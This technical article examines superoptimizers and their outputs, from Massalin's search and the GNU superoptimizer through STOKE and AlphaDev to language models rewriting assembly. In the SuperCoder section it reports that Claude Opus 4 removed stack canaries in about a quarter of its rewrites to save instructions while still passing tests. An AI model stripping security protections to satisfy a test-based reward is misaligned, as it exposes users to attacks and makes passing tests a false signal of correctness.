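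Shorter programs existed for small ranges of input. One divides numbers from 0 to 99 by ten in seven instructions. In effect, it multiplies by 13/128, which is slightly more than a tenth, and drops the fraction. This explains the method but doesn't show that the answers are right, because the earlier shifts also drop fractions. For 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, the value before the final shift is the smallest that gives the correct answer. To confirm the rounding, a reader must check the cases or prove a bound on the errors. The program works up to 102. At 103, an intermediate sum reaches 257, which doesn't fit in a byte, and the answer comes out as 6.

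### Checking by hand

Massalin called the manual check "not difficult" because the programs had only about 4 to 13 instructions. Massalin had not yet found an incorrect program. Few wrong programs passed the test on chosen inputs, so the test saved human work as well as computing time.

Massalin recommended the superoptimizer mainly as an aid for assembly programmers. An experienced programmer could use it on small sections of code "while retaining the overall logical flow that makes a program maintainable". Massalin had used it this way, along with a second optimizing program, to write the C library's printf function in 500 bytes. The eight-digit converter is a smaller example of the same arrangement, with dense code inside pieces that a person laid out.

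Later writers emphasized the missing proof more. Sasnauskas and colleagues describe both Massalin's system and the GNU superoptimizer as unsound, meaning they can accept a wrong program, and the *Survey on Instruction Selection* (2013) concludes that people have to inspect the results of both. Solvers later made this inspection unnecessary. *EPSO*, which also tries short programs before long ones, collected 795 rewrite rules that people can use without reading them first.

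### The GNU superoptimizer

In 1992 Granlund and Kenner published the GNU superoptimizer, or GSO, which they used mainly to find code without jumps. Massalin's system ran candidates directly on the processor, so it could search only for code its own machine could execute. GSO instead simulates the instructions in about 3,000 lines of C, so it can search on one machine for code that will run on another. The user picks the function to compute from a built-in list.

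GSO builds candidates one instruction at a time and keeps the intermediate results, so it computes a beginning shared by several programs only once. It reads a register only if it already holds an input or a result, and uses the carry only after an earlier instruction has set it. The last instruction must use the result or carry of the one before, or the earlier instruction would be useless. GSO never generates candidates that break these rules, whereas Massalin's system generated many of them and then discarded them.

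The search still grows exponentially with program length. Granlund and Kenner put the number of choices at each step between 100 and 1,000, so five instructions allow between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ candidates. Allowing every constant would make the search far larger, because a single instruction can contain any of more than four billion 32-bit numbers. GSO tries only five: −1, 0, 1 and the largest positive and negative numbers, so it might miss a program that depends on another constant, such as 55,536.

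GSO found every sequence in Granlund and Kenner's paper in a few seconds, but searching for a five-instruction sequence for a function with three inputs could take most of an hour. Documentation from GNU, the free-software project that distributes GSO, puts the usual limit at about five instructions, or four on Hewlett-Packard's PA-RISC processor, which has a richer instruction set. GSO's longest result was a seven-instruction program for the Motorola 68020, which took several weeks to find. Massalin had reported a 12-instruction program for the same processor. That search could probably reach longer programs because it allowed far fewer choices at each step.

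The programmer Henry Warren measured how search time grew with program length in a similar tool called Aha!. In *A Hacker's Assistant*, Warren (2008) reports that searching programs of three instructions took 0.33 seconds in one example, and searching programs of four took 101 seconds in another. He estimated that five instructions would take about 350 times as long as four, or 10 hours. At the same rate, six would take nearly five months.

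Better pruning reduces the number of choices per instruction, but the search time still multiplies with each instruction added. Bansal and Aiken point out that a copy from one register to another has 56 versions on a machine with eight registers, and that a search needs to try only one of them. HieraSynth, a system by Sirui Lu and Rastislav Bodík listed in the program of the SPLASH 2025 programming conference, splits an exhaustive search into parts and runs them in parallel. It finds programs seven or eight instructions long with up to 700 instructions to choose from, while earlier systems with similar instruction sets had found programs only one to three instructions long. STOKE gave up exhaustive search to reach longer programs.

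### How people explained GSO's output

Granlund and Kenner print more than 50 instruction sequences for the IBM RS/6000, some of which went into GCC, the GNU compiler. They explain only a handful, and only briefly. For example, one pair of instructions returns 1 if a number r is zero and 0 otherwise. The first instruction computes −r by flipping the bits of r and adding 1, which produces a carry only if r is zero. The second adds −r, r and the carry. Since −r and r cancel, the result is the carry.

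GSO found six pairs of instructions that test whether a number is at least zero, and Granlund and Kenner explain all six in one paragraph. Some flip the sign bit and move it to the lowest position. Others spread the sign bit across the whole register, which gives −1 or 0, and add 1. When there were several solutions, Granlund and Kenner chose one for the compiler by three criteria, which did not include readability: whether it accepted constants where programs often have them, how few spare registers it used, and whether the output could replace an input.

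GSO found a sequence of at most three instructions, all within the RS/6000's integer unit, for each of the 16 comparisons Granlund and Kenner tried. This was a surprise, because discussions with the processor's architects had led them to believe that many comparisons had no short sequence of this kind. GSO also found that adding the result of a comparison to another number could take fewer instructions than computing the comparison alone. Adding 1 to a if b is no larger than c takes two instructions. One subtracts b from c and sets the carry, and the other adds the carry to a. Computing the 1 or 0 alone takes three, because the RS/6000 cannot copy the carry into an ordinary register in one step.

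These sequences are surprising mainly because they depend on exact details of the processor. On the RS/6000, subtraction sets the carry to 1 if there was no borrow, whereas on the Motorola 68020 and Intel 80386 it sets the carry to 1 if there was a borrow. A reader who gets this rule wrong will misread even a two-instruction program. Granlund and Kenner mention a proficient assembly programmer who had written compilers for both the 80386 and the RS/6000 and was still surprised by the difference.

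GSO's signum for the RS/6000 is one of the sequences that Granlund and Kenner print without explanation. Its three instructions are:

- a r4,r3,r3
- sfe r5,r3,r4
- sfe r6,r5,r3

The input x is in r3, and each instruction lists its destination register first. The first instruction doubles x and produces a carry c, which is 1 only if x is negative. Each sfe flips the bits of its first source register, then adds the second source register and the carry. The second instruction computes (−1 − x) + 2x + c, which is x − 1 + c, and produces a new carry d, which is 1 only if x is positive. The third flips the bits of that result and adds x and d, which leaves d − c. This is 1 for positive x, 0 for zero and −1 for negative x. The program computes the same function as the 68020 version and is one instruction shorter, but Massalin's explanation of signum doesn't apply to it.

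Other odd details have no reason behind them. An early version of GSO produced sequences that cleared every bit of a register except the sign bit, although the next step ignored the sign bit. Setting the whole register to zero would have been simpler, but that version didn't include the operation. Aha! found an absolute-value program that shifts its input right by 30 places, where a programmer would expect 31. Both work, and Aha! tried 30 first. A reader could spend a long time looking for a purpose behind either detail.

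Programs of the same length can also differ a lot in how hard they are to explain. Warren asked Aha! to exchange the two lowest bits of a number x, which takes seven instructions in the obvious way. It found 20 solutions with four instructions, 12 of which used division. One solution without division calculates (x + 3) and 2, shifts the number 3 right by that many places, and combines the result with x by exclusive or, which flips the bits of x wherever the other number has a 1. Exchanging two bits changes nothing if they are equal and flips both if they differ. The shift produces 0 in the first case and 3 in the second, so the program flips neither bit or both. (On most processors it needs a fifth instruction to load the 3.)

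One of the division-based solutions shifts x left by 30 places to get n, divides n by n − 1, and adds the quotient to x. Warren prints it without explanation. The quotient has to be 1 to turn 01 into 10, −1 to turn 10 into 01, and 0 otherwise.

| Lowest bits of x | n | n − 1 | Quotient, without its fraction | New lowest bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 00 |
| 01 | 1,073,741,824 | 1,073,741,823 | 1 | 10 |
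| 10 | −2,147,483,648 | 2,147,483,647 | −1 | 01 |
| 11 | −1,073,741,824 | −1,073,741,825 | 0 | 11 |

The row for 10 works only because of overflow. Subtracting 1 from the most negative 32-bit number gives the largest positive one, so the quotient is −1. Without overflow, the quotient would be 0 and the bits would not move.

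## STOKE and search by random changes

STOKE makes millions of random changes to a program and tends to keep the ones that help. It can therefore find programs too long for exhaustive search, though it may miss the best one. Schkufza and colleagues presented it in 2013. It could use a large part of the nearly 400 types of instruction on 64-bit x86 processors, the kind in most PCs. Its best-known result is eleven instructions long. Even with a single version of each of 400 instructions, there would be about 4 × 10²⁸ programs of that length. STOKE took at most an hour to find the result on 80 processor cores. Each core tried about 50,000 candidates a second, so together they tried no more than about 14 billion.

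### Scoring a wrong program

STOKE scores each candidate with a cost function that adds a measure of its errors to its estimated running time. To measure the errors, STOKE runs the candidate on 32 test inputs and counts the output bits that differ from the target's, with extra penalties for errors such as reading memory that the target never reads.

Counting wrong bits gives partial credit to a program that is nearly right. If every wrong program got the same score, a random search would have nothing to guide it.

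STOKE also gives credit for a correct value in the wrong place. Suppose the target leaves 1111 in a four-bit register, and a candidate leaves 0000 there but 1111 in another register. A strict count of wrong bits gives four, the worst possible score. STOKE accepts the value in the other register and adds only a small penalty for the location. On one benchmark, a search with this relaxed count found a correct program. In the same time, a search with the strict count did little better than a purely random one.

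### Four kinds of change and one rule

A candidate has 50 slots, each of which holds an instruction or is empty. About half of STOKE's changes replace an operand, a register or constant that an instruction uses. The rest are split about equally among three other kinds. One replaces an instruction's operation but keeps its operands, for example by turning an addition into a subtraction. Another swaps two instructions. The third replaces a whole instruction with a random one or with an empty slot.

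STOKE always keeps a change that lowers the cost or leaves it the same. If a change raises the cost, STOKE keeps it with probability

exp(−β × (new cost − old cost)), where β = 0.1.

The search therefore accepts about 90% of changes that make one more bit wrong, 37% of those that make ten more wrong, and less than 1% of those that make fifty more wrong. (One formula in the 2012 preprint uses the ratio of the two costs instead of their difference, but the surrounding formulas require the difference.) Accepting some bad changes lets the search leave a program that no single change can improve.

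The rule also saves time. STOKE draws its random number before running the tests, which sets the highest cost it will accept. A draw of 0.5, for example, lets the cost rise by up to 6.9. Once a candidate's running total passes the limit, STOKE rejects it and skips the remaining tests.

In the long run, this procedure visits programs with better scores more often than those with worse ones. A run of fixed length isn't certain to reach the program with the best score, so a result from STOKE, unlike one from Massalin's search, isn't evidence that no shorter program exists.

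### Starting from random code

An early version of STOKE started from unoptimized compiler output. Its results regularly matched the code that gcc, the GNU compiler, produces at its highest optimization setting, but rarely matched code written by experts. Compiler output and expert code often use different methods, and no series of small improvements leads from one to the other. The search would have had to build the new program beside the old one, with the score getting worse until it deleted the old one.

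Schkufza and colleagues therefore split the search into two phases. The synthesis phase starts from random instructions and ignores speed, so it can find a correct program that has nothing in common with the target. The optimization phase starts from the target or from a program found by synthesis, and uses both parts of the cost function. It may pass through incorrect programs before reaching a faster correct one. A solver still checks candidates that pass every test. Finally, STOKE times the best candidates on a real processor and returns the fastest.

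Synthesis works best when the search can find a program piece by piece, with each piece making more of the output correct. This probably helps readers too, since such a program is more likely to have pieces they can understand separately.

### One multiplication instead of four

The eleven-instruction program comes from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. It is the inner step of Montgomery multiplication, a method for multiplying very large numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by another number. The step multiplies two 64-bit numbers and adds two more to the product. One factor comes as two 32-bit halves, and the 128-bit result fills two registers.

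Gcc's version has 27 instructions. It multiplies the way people multiply two-digit numbers by hand, forming four partial products and adding them with carries. STOKE's version does the multiplication with a single x86 instruction, which multiplies two 64-bit numbers and returns all 128 bits. The whole version is 16 lines shorter than gcc's, 1.6 times as fast, and slightly faster than the assembly an expert wrote for OpenSSL.

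The listing writes the destination last, as Massalin did. The name edx refers to the lower half of register rdx.

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| shlq 32, rcx | move the factor's upper half into position |
| mov edx, edx | clear the upper half of rdx |
| xorq rdx, rcx | join the two halves in rcx |
| movq rcx, rax | copy the factor into rax |
| mulq rsi | multiply rax by rsi; the upper half of the product goes into rdx, the lower half into rax |
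| addq r8, rdi | add the two extra numbers together |
| adcq 0, rdx | add the carry to the upper half |
| addq rdi, rax | add their sum to the lower half |
| adcq 0, rdx | add the carry to the upper half |
| movq rdx, r8 | put the upper half in its output register |
| movq rax, rdi | put the lower half in its output register |

The second instruction clears the upper half of rdx, though it appears to do nothing because it copies a register to itself. On these processors, writing to the lower half of a register sets the upper half to zero. Without this instruction, anything left in the upper half of rdx would corrupt the factor. Gcc's version contains the same instruction, so the trick isn't unique to STOKE. The multiplication also takes some knowledge to read, since the instruction lists only one of its factors and neither of its destinations.

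The last carry can't overflow the upper half. If N is 2⁶⁴, the largest possible result is (N − 1)² + 2(N − 1), which equals N² − 1, the largest number that fits in 128 bits.

Schkufza and colleagues believed this was the fastest possible x86 program for the job. A reader who has followed the program can still remove two instructions. Copying edx, which holds the factor's lower half, into eax also clears the upper half of rax. The factor's upper half can then be combined with the lower half in rax, which saves one copy. Adding rax to rdi, instead of rdi to rax, leaves the lower half of the result in its output register and makes the last instruction unnecessary. The nine-instruction version may not run measurably faster, because copying between registers takes very little time, but STOKE's estimate of its running time should be lower.

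This case may be easier for a person than for the solver, because a person needs only the rule for multiplying out brackets to see that four partial products add up to one wide product. Solvers are slow at multiplication, so STOKE's solver used only the fact that multiplying the same inputs always gives the same output. That isn't enough to prove the two results equal, and a later version of STOKE added special axioms about multiplication.

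### A cycle through three values

The next example takes a number x that equals a, b or c and returns the next one in the cycle, so a becomes b, b becomes c and c becomes a. The original code comes from *Hacker's Delight*, Warren's book of programming tricks. The code turns the tests "x equals c" and "x equals a" into masks of all ones or all zeros, like those in Massalin's minimum program, and combines the masks with a, b and c by exclusive or. The book recommends this for processors without conditional moves. Gcc translates it literally into 15 instructions, although x86 has conditional moves.

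STOKE found five instructions. Below, a is 10, b is 20 and c is 30. Register edi holds x, esi holds a, edx holds b and ecx holds c.

| Instruction | Effect | x = 10 | x = 20 | x = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cmpl edi, ecx | compare x with c | different | different | equal |
| cmovel esi, ecx | if equal, copy a into ecx | ecx = 30 | ecx = 30 | ecx = 10 |
| xorl edi, esi | combine x and a by exclusive or | zero | not zero | not zero |
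| cmovel edx, ecx | if the last result was zero, copy b into ecx | ecx = 20 | ecx = 30 | ecx = 10 |
| movq rcx, rax | return ecx | 20 | 30 | 10 |

The program starts with c as its answer, changes it to a if x equals c, and changes it to b if x equals a. That is close to how a programmer would describe the task, and much easier to follow than the original. The one odd step is the exclusive or, which tests whether x and a are equal. It gives zero exactly when they are, and sets the flag that the next instruction reads. Nothing later uses the number it leaves in esi, so an ordinary comparison would have worked just as well.

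Schkufza and colleagues reported that STOKE found a different method for seven of their 28 benchmarks. All seven depend on instructions that do more work than those in the original programs. Three use popcnt, which counts the 1s in a binary number. For example, a program can test whether a number is a power of two by checking that it contains exactly one 1. Two of the seven use the wide multiplication, one uses conditional moves, and one uses vector instructions, which operate on several numbers at once. A reader who knows what the instruction does can understand most of how the program works. These programs are short partly because STOKE removed tricks that people had written for simpler processors.

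### A correct idea in an incorrect listing

The vector example is SAXPY, a standard linear algebra routine that multiplies each element of a list x by a constant a and adds the matching element of a list y. The benchmark does this for four 32-bit integers. Gcc's code handles them one at a time in 23 instructions. STOKE's code uses seven instructions to copy a into all four positions of a 128-bit register, multiply by four elements of x, add four elements of y and store the results.

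The idea is simple and correct, but the code in the 2012 preprint implements it incorrectly. It multiplies and adds 16-bit pieces, although the elements have 32 bits. If a is 1, an element of x is 65,536 and the matching element of y is 0, the answer should be 65,536. The printed code returns 0 because it multiplies only the matching halves of a and x, and each pair contains a 0. Replacing the two instructions with their 32-bit counterparts, pmulld and paddd, fixes the problem.

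A correct solver check would have rejected the printed version. The preprint may contain a misprint, or STOKE's description of these instructions may have been wrong. Either way, a reader could explain what the program is meant to do without noticing that it fails.

### Loops and misleading near misses

STOKE could not optimize whole loops. One benchmark doubles every number in a linked list, in which each item stores the address of the next. STOKE improved the instructions inside the loop, but its code still wrote the current address to memory and read it back on every pass. Gcc's code kept the address in a register and was faster.

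Synthesis also failed on three benchmarks from *Hacker's Delight*. One rounds a number up to the next power of two. Since a power of two contains a single 1, a program that always returns zero gets every bit right except one. It therefore scores as nearly correct, but it contains no part of the real calculation for the search to build on. The other two benchmarks have similar nearly correct programs. For all three, the optimization phase alone produced code about as fast as the compilers'.

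Later work extended STOKE to some kinds of loop. But the project's code repository, StanfordPL's *STOKE*, describes it as a research prototype that nobody is actively developing, and warns users not to expect it to improve ordinary loops that gcc has already optimized.

### What two students found

In 2022, two bachelor's students at Delft University of Technology tested STOKE independently. In *Evaluating STOKE*, Kowalewski (2022) repeated four of the original benchmarks. STOKE's program for counting 1s ran 10% to 14% faster than gcc's, while its SAXPY and linked-list programs ran at almost the same speed as gcc's. Results on new programs were mostly worse. Three programs ran 3% to 15% slower than gcc's versions, and one crashed.

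The best result was a 51% speedup on the three-value cycle, from a program of four instructions. As printed, though, the program always returns c. Its first two instructions move c into the return register, and the other two affect a register that the function doesn't return. It is therefore correct when x equals b and wrong when x equals a or c, unless some of the three values coincide. Random tests almost never make two values equal, a weakness Bansal and Aiken had already run into. Kowalewski cited the program as an example of a really smart optimization.

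Another of the thesis's rewrites combines three elements of an array. Kowalewski reported that it was at least 6% faster than gcc's code, although the table of results lists a longer running time for the rewrite. The printed program has eleven instructions, including a rotation by zero places and a copy through a vector register. It computes the correct answer, but the last instruction copies that answer into the return register only if the final byte of the array's memory address contains an odd number of 1 bits. Otherwise the function returns one of the positions it received as input. The result is right for an array at an address ending in hexadecimal 10 but wrong for one at an address ending in 30. Presumably none of the tests used an address whose final byte has an even number of 1 bits.

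In *Evaluating Stochastic Floating-Point Superoptimization with STOKE*, the other student, Schaap (2022), tried STOKE on programs that work with fractions. STOKE optimized a signum function five times, and all five results were wrong for zero, an input that Massalin had put among the first three tests. For a function that sums evenly spaced numbers, STOKE found one rewrite, which could run forever.

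The listing has a simpler fault than the rounding of fractions, which Schaap blamed: its loop stops only if the requested number of steps is exactly one. For any larger number, the loop never stops. For zero or a negative number, the function skips the loop and correctly returns 0. The tests probably covered only zero or negative numbers, since a random positive number of steps would usually be hundreds of millions or more.

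STOKE can check a program with a solver or, as in StanfordPL's tutorial, accept one that passes a larger set of tests. The tutorial warns that poorly chosen tests lead to wrong programs. For example, if no test uses a number longer than 32 bits, STOKE may choose a version of popcnt that ignores the upper half of the register. The students would have caught their errors in the three-value cycle and the sum by reading the code. Neither program requires any insight to read, because the reader only has to follow each instruction and ask what happens when two values are equal or when the loop runs more than once.

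One programmer who used STOKE on part of a PNG image decoder said in an online discussion that they usually worked out what STOKE's output did, then wrote equivalent code by hand in C or Rust. STOKE sometimes found ideas that a person would never have thought of, but the code it produced was too hard to maintain to use directly, and the search could give a different answer each time.

### Language models that rewrite assembly

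Language models can now rewrite much longer programs. For *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) collected 8,072 assembly programs from programming competitions. The programs included loops and averaged 130 lines, many times the length of any rewrite printed in the STOKE paper. Each model received the original C program and gcc's fully optimized assembly, and had to write a faster version.

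Most of the 23 existing models did badly. The best, Claude Opus 4, passed all the tests on 51.5% of the 200 evaluation programs, with an average speedup of 1.43 times. This average counts every failed or slower program as no speedup, since a user could go back to gcc's version. Wei and colleagues then trained a small model by trial and error. Its reward was the speedup, or zero if its program failed any test. Its success rate rose from 61.4% to 95.0% and its average speedup from 1.10 to 1.46 times. Choosing the best of eight attempts raised the speedup to 1.93 times. These models date from 2025, so current ones may do considerably better.

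Even the trained model depended on gcc. When given only the C program, it produced no code that assembled. This dependence may help readers, who can compare the new code line by line with the gcc code it started from. They have no such original to compare when STOKE synthesizes code from random instructions.

No solver checked any of these programs, because existing equivalence checkers can't handle such complicated loops and branches. On average, each program had about nine tests, which together ran 96.2% of its lines. But running a line once doesn't show that it works for every input. *InCoder-32B* (2026), which describes a model for industrial code, uses the same benchmark and also judges correctness by the tests.

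The models gave no explanations either. The prompt told them to output only assembly, without comments. DeepSeek-R1 often wrote a long analysis of the instructions and possible improvements instead. It never produced a program that assembled, so it scored zero.

Wei and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4's best attempts with gcc's code and found nine types of change. Language models helped sort the changes, and people checked the results. About 68% of the successful rewrites reorganized a loop, and 45% simplified some arithmetic. These labels help a reader know what to look for, but they don't explain how a particular program works. The researchers also found it hard to tell which changes had made the programs faster, because most programs contained several.

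In about a quarter of the programs, Claude had removed the stack canary, a value the compiler places in memory so that the program can detect when an input has overwritten data it shouldn't reach. Attackers often overwrite data this way. Removing the canary saves a few instructions, and the program still passes any test that doesn't include such an attack. A reader who knew what the canary was for would probably want to restore it.

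One of the two examples that Wei and colleagues print in full replaces a loop that counts 1s with a single popcnt instruction. StanfordPL's tutorial contains essentially the same loop and the same answer, so the example can't show whether the model derived the replacement or reproduced it from its training data.

Other recent systems also rely on people to explain their output. In *QiMeng-NeuComBack* (2025), a language model translates a compiler's internal code into assembly, and the researchers explain selected results. One program compares several values at once, producing a row of bits that marks the matches. It then uses an instruction to find the position of the lowest 1, which gives the first match without a loop.

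*AsmEvo* (2026) uses AI agents to rewrite programs for AMD graphics processors when the source code isn't available. It recovers the assembly from the compiled program, lets agents edit it and compares the results with those of the original. To understand one of these rewrites, a person would first have to work out what the original program did.

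## AlphaDev's sorting routines

Mankowitz and colleagues at Google DeepMind built AlphaDev, whose best-known programs sort a few numbers, so a reader knows from the start what they should compute. The programs that sort a fixed quantity of numbers have 17 to 91 instructions, but the published explanations cover only small parts of them.

### Sorting networks

AlphaDev had to beat sorting networks, which are fixed lists of compare-and-swap steps, called comparators, that sort any input of a given length. One network for three numbers orders the second and third, then the first and third, then the first and second. It turns 9, 8, 7 into 9, 7, 8, then 8, 7, 9, and finally 7, 8, 9. The steps are the same for every input, so the program needs no jumps.

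Each comparator is the four-instruction compare-and-swap, which includes one copy. The program also has to read each number from memory and write it back, so a network with c comparators for n numbers takes 4c + 2n instructions, or 18 for three numbers with three comparators. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp note that researchers found the smallest possible networks for up to eight numbers in the 1960s, so AlphaDev couldn't drop a whole comparator at those sizes. It saved single instructions inside the comparators.

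### One instruction at a time

Mankowitz and colleagues turned programming into a single-player game. The game starts with an empty program, and each move appends one instruction. After every move, the system runs the unfinished program on test inputs and compares the results with the correct ones. The reward goes up with correct results and down with either the program's length or its measured running time.

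A neural network receives the program so far, together with the contents of the registers and memory after each test. It estimates which instructions are worth trying next and how well the game is likely to end. AlphaDev uses these estimates to explore possible continuations before picking each move, then trains the network on the finished games. DeepMind's earlier system AlphaZero learned chess and Go in much the same way. Training AlphaDev took two days at most.

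AlphaDev starts without a program to improve and only adds instructions one at a time at the end, whereas STOKE changes instructions anywhere in a complete program. For most of the sorting routines, AlphaDev's target was just a list of inputs and correct outputs.

Some rules kept the game small. For example, AlphaDev had to read memory locations in order and could read each one only once. The 17-instruction program in Mankowitz and colleagues' supplement breaks both rules, since it reads the first number last and the third number twice. It presumably comes from a run with different rules.

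The table compares the shortest programs AlphaDev found with the human-designed ones. AlphaDev's lengths for six, seven and eight numbers come from Google DeepMind's code repository, *AlphaDev* (2023). The human lengths in those rows are AlphaDev's lengths plus the savings that Mankowitz and colleagues report, and they agree with the formula 4c + 2n.

| Numbers to sort | Comparators in the network | Human-designed program | AlphaDev | Instructions saved |
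|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| 5 | 9 | 46 | 42 | 4 |
| 6 | 12 | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| 7 | 16 | 78 | 76 | 2 |
| 8 | 19 | 92 | 91 | 1 |
| up to 3 | – | 33 | 21 | 12 |
| up to 4 | – | 66 | 37 | 29 |
| up to 5 | – | 115 | 63 | 52 |

The last three rows are for programs that must first find out how many numbers there are to sort. These programs contain jumps, and AlphaDev saved the most on them.

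For routines that sort a fixed quantity of numbers, the savings are small, and beyond five numbers they shrink as the programs grow. If the 91-instruction program follows the standard network, it is the familiar 92-instruction program with one copy instruction removed. Someone who knows sorting networks would then only have to explain why that instruction is unnecessary, even though the program is more than five times as long as the one for three numbers.

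### A program that sorts only zeros and ones

Only the order of the inputs matters to these programs, so AlphaDev could prove one correct by running it on every possible ordering, including ties. Three numbers have 13 orderings, but six have 4,683 and eight have 545,835, which is too many to test after every move.

A sorting network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones will sort any sequence. This well-known result, the zero-one principle, reduces the number of tests a network needs. If a network put 7 before 4, replacing every input of at least 7 with a one and every smaller input with a zero would expose the error. The comparators would move these digits along the same paths, so a one would come out before a zero. A network for eight numbers therefore needs only 2⁸ = 256 tests.

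The principle fails for programs that can separate a comparison from the moves that follow it. Mankowitz and colleagues give a counterexample with 26 instructions, two fewer than the best program for four numbers. It sorts all 16 sequences of four zeros and ones but not 4, 3, 2, 1. They attribute the failure to conditional moves, which can treat the original numbers differently from the zeros and ones that replace them. They don't trace this program, but its code shows what happens. It treats the third number as the smallest whenever that number is less than the larger of the second and fourth. This works for zeros and ones, because a number that is less than another must be zero. With 4, 3, 2, 1, the third number is 2, which is less than 3, so the program puts 2 first and returns 2, 2, 3, 4, losing the 1.

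A search that relied on these tests would have accepted a wrong program as a new record. Mankowitz and colleagues proved that the principle holds if conditional moves involve only values between the two numbers last compared. They also found a way to check this condition using zeros and ones, and restricted AlphaDev to programs that pass the check. The restriction could rule out some shorter correct programs, so AlphaDev's programs for six to eight numbers may not be the shortest possible.

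### The swap move

AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers saves one instruction, in the last comparator. With inputs A, B and C, the first comparator orders B and C, so B is at most C from then on. The second orders A and C, leaving min(A, C) in first place and max(A, C) in third. The last comparator orders min(A, C) and B, so the first output is min(A, B, C).

Mankowitz and colleagues explain that because B is at most C, min(A, B) gives the same result as min(A, B, C). They call this shortcut the AlphaDev swap move.

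The formula shows that the output is correct, but a reader has to trace the registers to see why a copy instruction can be removed. The table below starts after the first comparator has put B and C in order. At that point, registers P, Q and R hold A, B and C, and S is a spare register.

| Step | A = 5, B = 2, C = 7 | A = 9, B = 2, C = 7 |
|---|---|---|
| copy R into S | S = 7 | S = 7 |
| compare P with R | less | greater |
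| if greater, copy P into R | R = 7 | R = 9 |
| if less, copy P into S | S = 5 | S = 7 |
| *removed: copy S into P* | *P would stay 5* | *P would become 7* |
| compare S with Q | greater | greater |
| if greater or equal, copy Q into P | P = 2 | P = 2 |
| if greater or equal, copy S into Q | Q = 5 | Q = 7 |
| result (P, Q, R) | 2, 5, 7 | 2, 7, 9 |

Before the last comparison, S holds min(A, C), while P still holds A. The removed instruction would have made them equal. In both columns, the difference has no effect because the program then overwrites P with B. It would matter only if P kept its value, which happens when min(A, C) is less than B. Since B is at most C, min(A, C) must then be A, which P already holds.

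The explanation also lets a reader predict when the shortcut fails. Without the first comparator, the program would turn the inputs 5, 7 and 2 into 5, 7 and 5, losing the 2.

Ullrich and Hack point out that standard compiler optimizations can't delete the copy, because doing so requires reasoning about minimums and maximums. Mankowitz and Michi write in DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (2023), that the shortcut "looks like a mistake". They compare it to move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in 2016, astonishing onlookers. But the reason the shortcut works can be explained in one line, and that explanation was published with the discovery. Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp later turned it into a general rule.

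### Two readers and a figure

Readers still had trouble with the published version. The figure in the paper shows only the last two comparators. Justine (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, turned it into runnable code, gave it 3, 1, 2, and got 2, 1, 3. Justine attributed the wrong order to the missing first comparator, and that explanation seemed sufficient.

But the first comparator would have changed nothing, because the last two inputs, 1 and 2, were already in order. The real cause is the order of the operands. In the paper's notation, comparing P with R and then moving "if greater" tests whether P is greater than R. In an actual assembler syntax that puts the destination last, the same instructions test whether R is greater than P. Justine's version kept the written order, which reversed both comparisons. That version works only when the last two inputs are in descending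 order, as in 3, 2, 1, which it sorts correctly.

The programmer zeux (2023), in *On Nature paper about sorting algorithms*, reversed the operands. That version sorts 3, 1, 2 correctly but can mishandle ties, because zeux, like Justine, transcribes the final moves as "if greater" instead of "if greater or equal". This is harmless when the copy is present. Without the copy, the inputs 9, 2, 2 give 9, 2, 9, because S and Q both hold 2, so neither move happens and P keeps the 9. The complete 17-instruction program in the supplement handles ties correctly.

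A reader can therefore understand the idea behind the swap move and still have a program that loses a number. The second weakness of Justine's explanation was that it sounded right and nobody needed to test it once the complete program worked.

### The copy move

The other shortcut comes from the program for eight numbers. It applies to three comparators in a row on four values, A, B, C and D. The first orders A and D, the second orders min(A, D) and C, and the third orders the smallest of those three and B. Together they produce:

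- min(A, B, C, D)
- max(B, min(A, C, D))
- max(C, min(A, D))
- max(A, D)

AlphaDev's version computes the second output as max(B, min(A, C)), which takes one fewer instruction. Mankowitz and colleagues justify this with the condition that D is at least min(A, C) whenever the program reaches this point. Leaving D out therefore doesn't change the minimum of A, C and D.

For example, let A = 5, B = 1, C = 3 and D = 4. Then min(A, C) is 3, D is larger, and both versions return 1, 3, 4, 5. With A = 5, B = 4, C = 6 and D = 3, the condition fails because min(A, C) is 5. The original returns 3, 4, 6, 5, which later comparators can still put in order. The shortened version returns 3, 5, 6, 5, and later comparators can't recover the missing 4.

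The algebra of the copy move is as easy as that of the swap move, but the condition is harder to confirm. For three numbers, a reader can see the comparator that makes B at most C. For eight, Mankowitz and colleagues write only that "one can show" the condition. It would follow, for instance, if an earlier comparator had put C and D in order. Checking this requires the preceding part of the network, which neither the paper nor the supplement prints, so readers have to take the condition on trust or derive it from the released code.

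### Sorting up to four numbers

The human-designed program for sorting up to four numbers checks the length of the list and then runs a separate network for two, three or four numbers. By the formula above, the three networks take 8, 18 and 28 instructions, or 54 of the program's 66. The other 12 are used to select which network to run.

AlphaDev's program works differently. If there are two numbers, it sorts them and stops. Otherwise it immediately sorts the first three. If there is a fourth, a simplified routine then puts it in its place. Given 5, 2, 7, 3, the program first produces 2, 5, 7 and then inserts the 3.

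This saves work because sorting four numbers from scratch takes five comparators, while inserting one number into a sorted list of three needs only three. The program also uses the same code for the first three numbers whether or not there is a fourth. Programmers will recognize the insertion as a step of insertion sort, which beginners learn. This plan is the largest idea in any of AlphaDev's programs and probably the easiest to explain.

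This plan doesn't account for all 37 instructions, however. Ordinary code for two numbers would take 8 instructions and AlphaDev's code for three would take 17, for a total of 25. Three ordinary comparators would use the remaining 12, leaving none for reading and writing the fourth number or checking the length. If the 37-instruction program follows this plan, it must take other shortcuts, which Mankowitz and colleagues don't describe.

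The 21-instruction program for sorting up to three numbers must also share code between its two-number and three-number cases. Sorting three numbers takes 17 instructions, and the remaining four are too few for a separate two-number sort.

### One addition that tests and clears a bit

AlphaDev also worked on a decoder for VarInts, a format that stores small numbers in fewer bytes. The format splits a number into groups of seven bits and puts the lowest group first. The eighth bit of each byte, the continuation bit, is 1 if another byte follows. The number 300 is 2 × 128 + 44, so its first byte holds 44 and a continuation bit of 1, which together make 172. The second byte holds 2.

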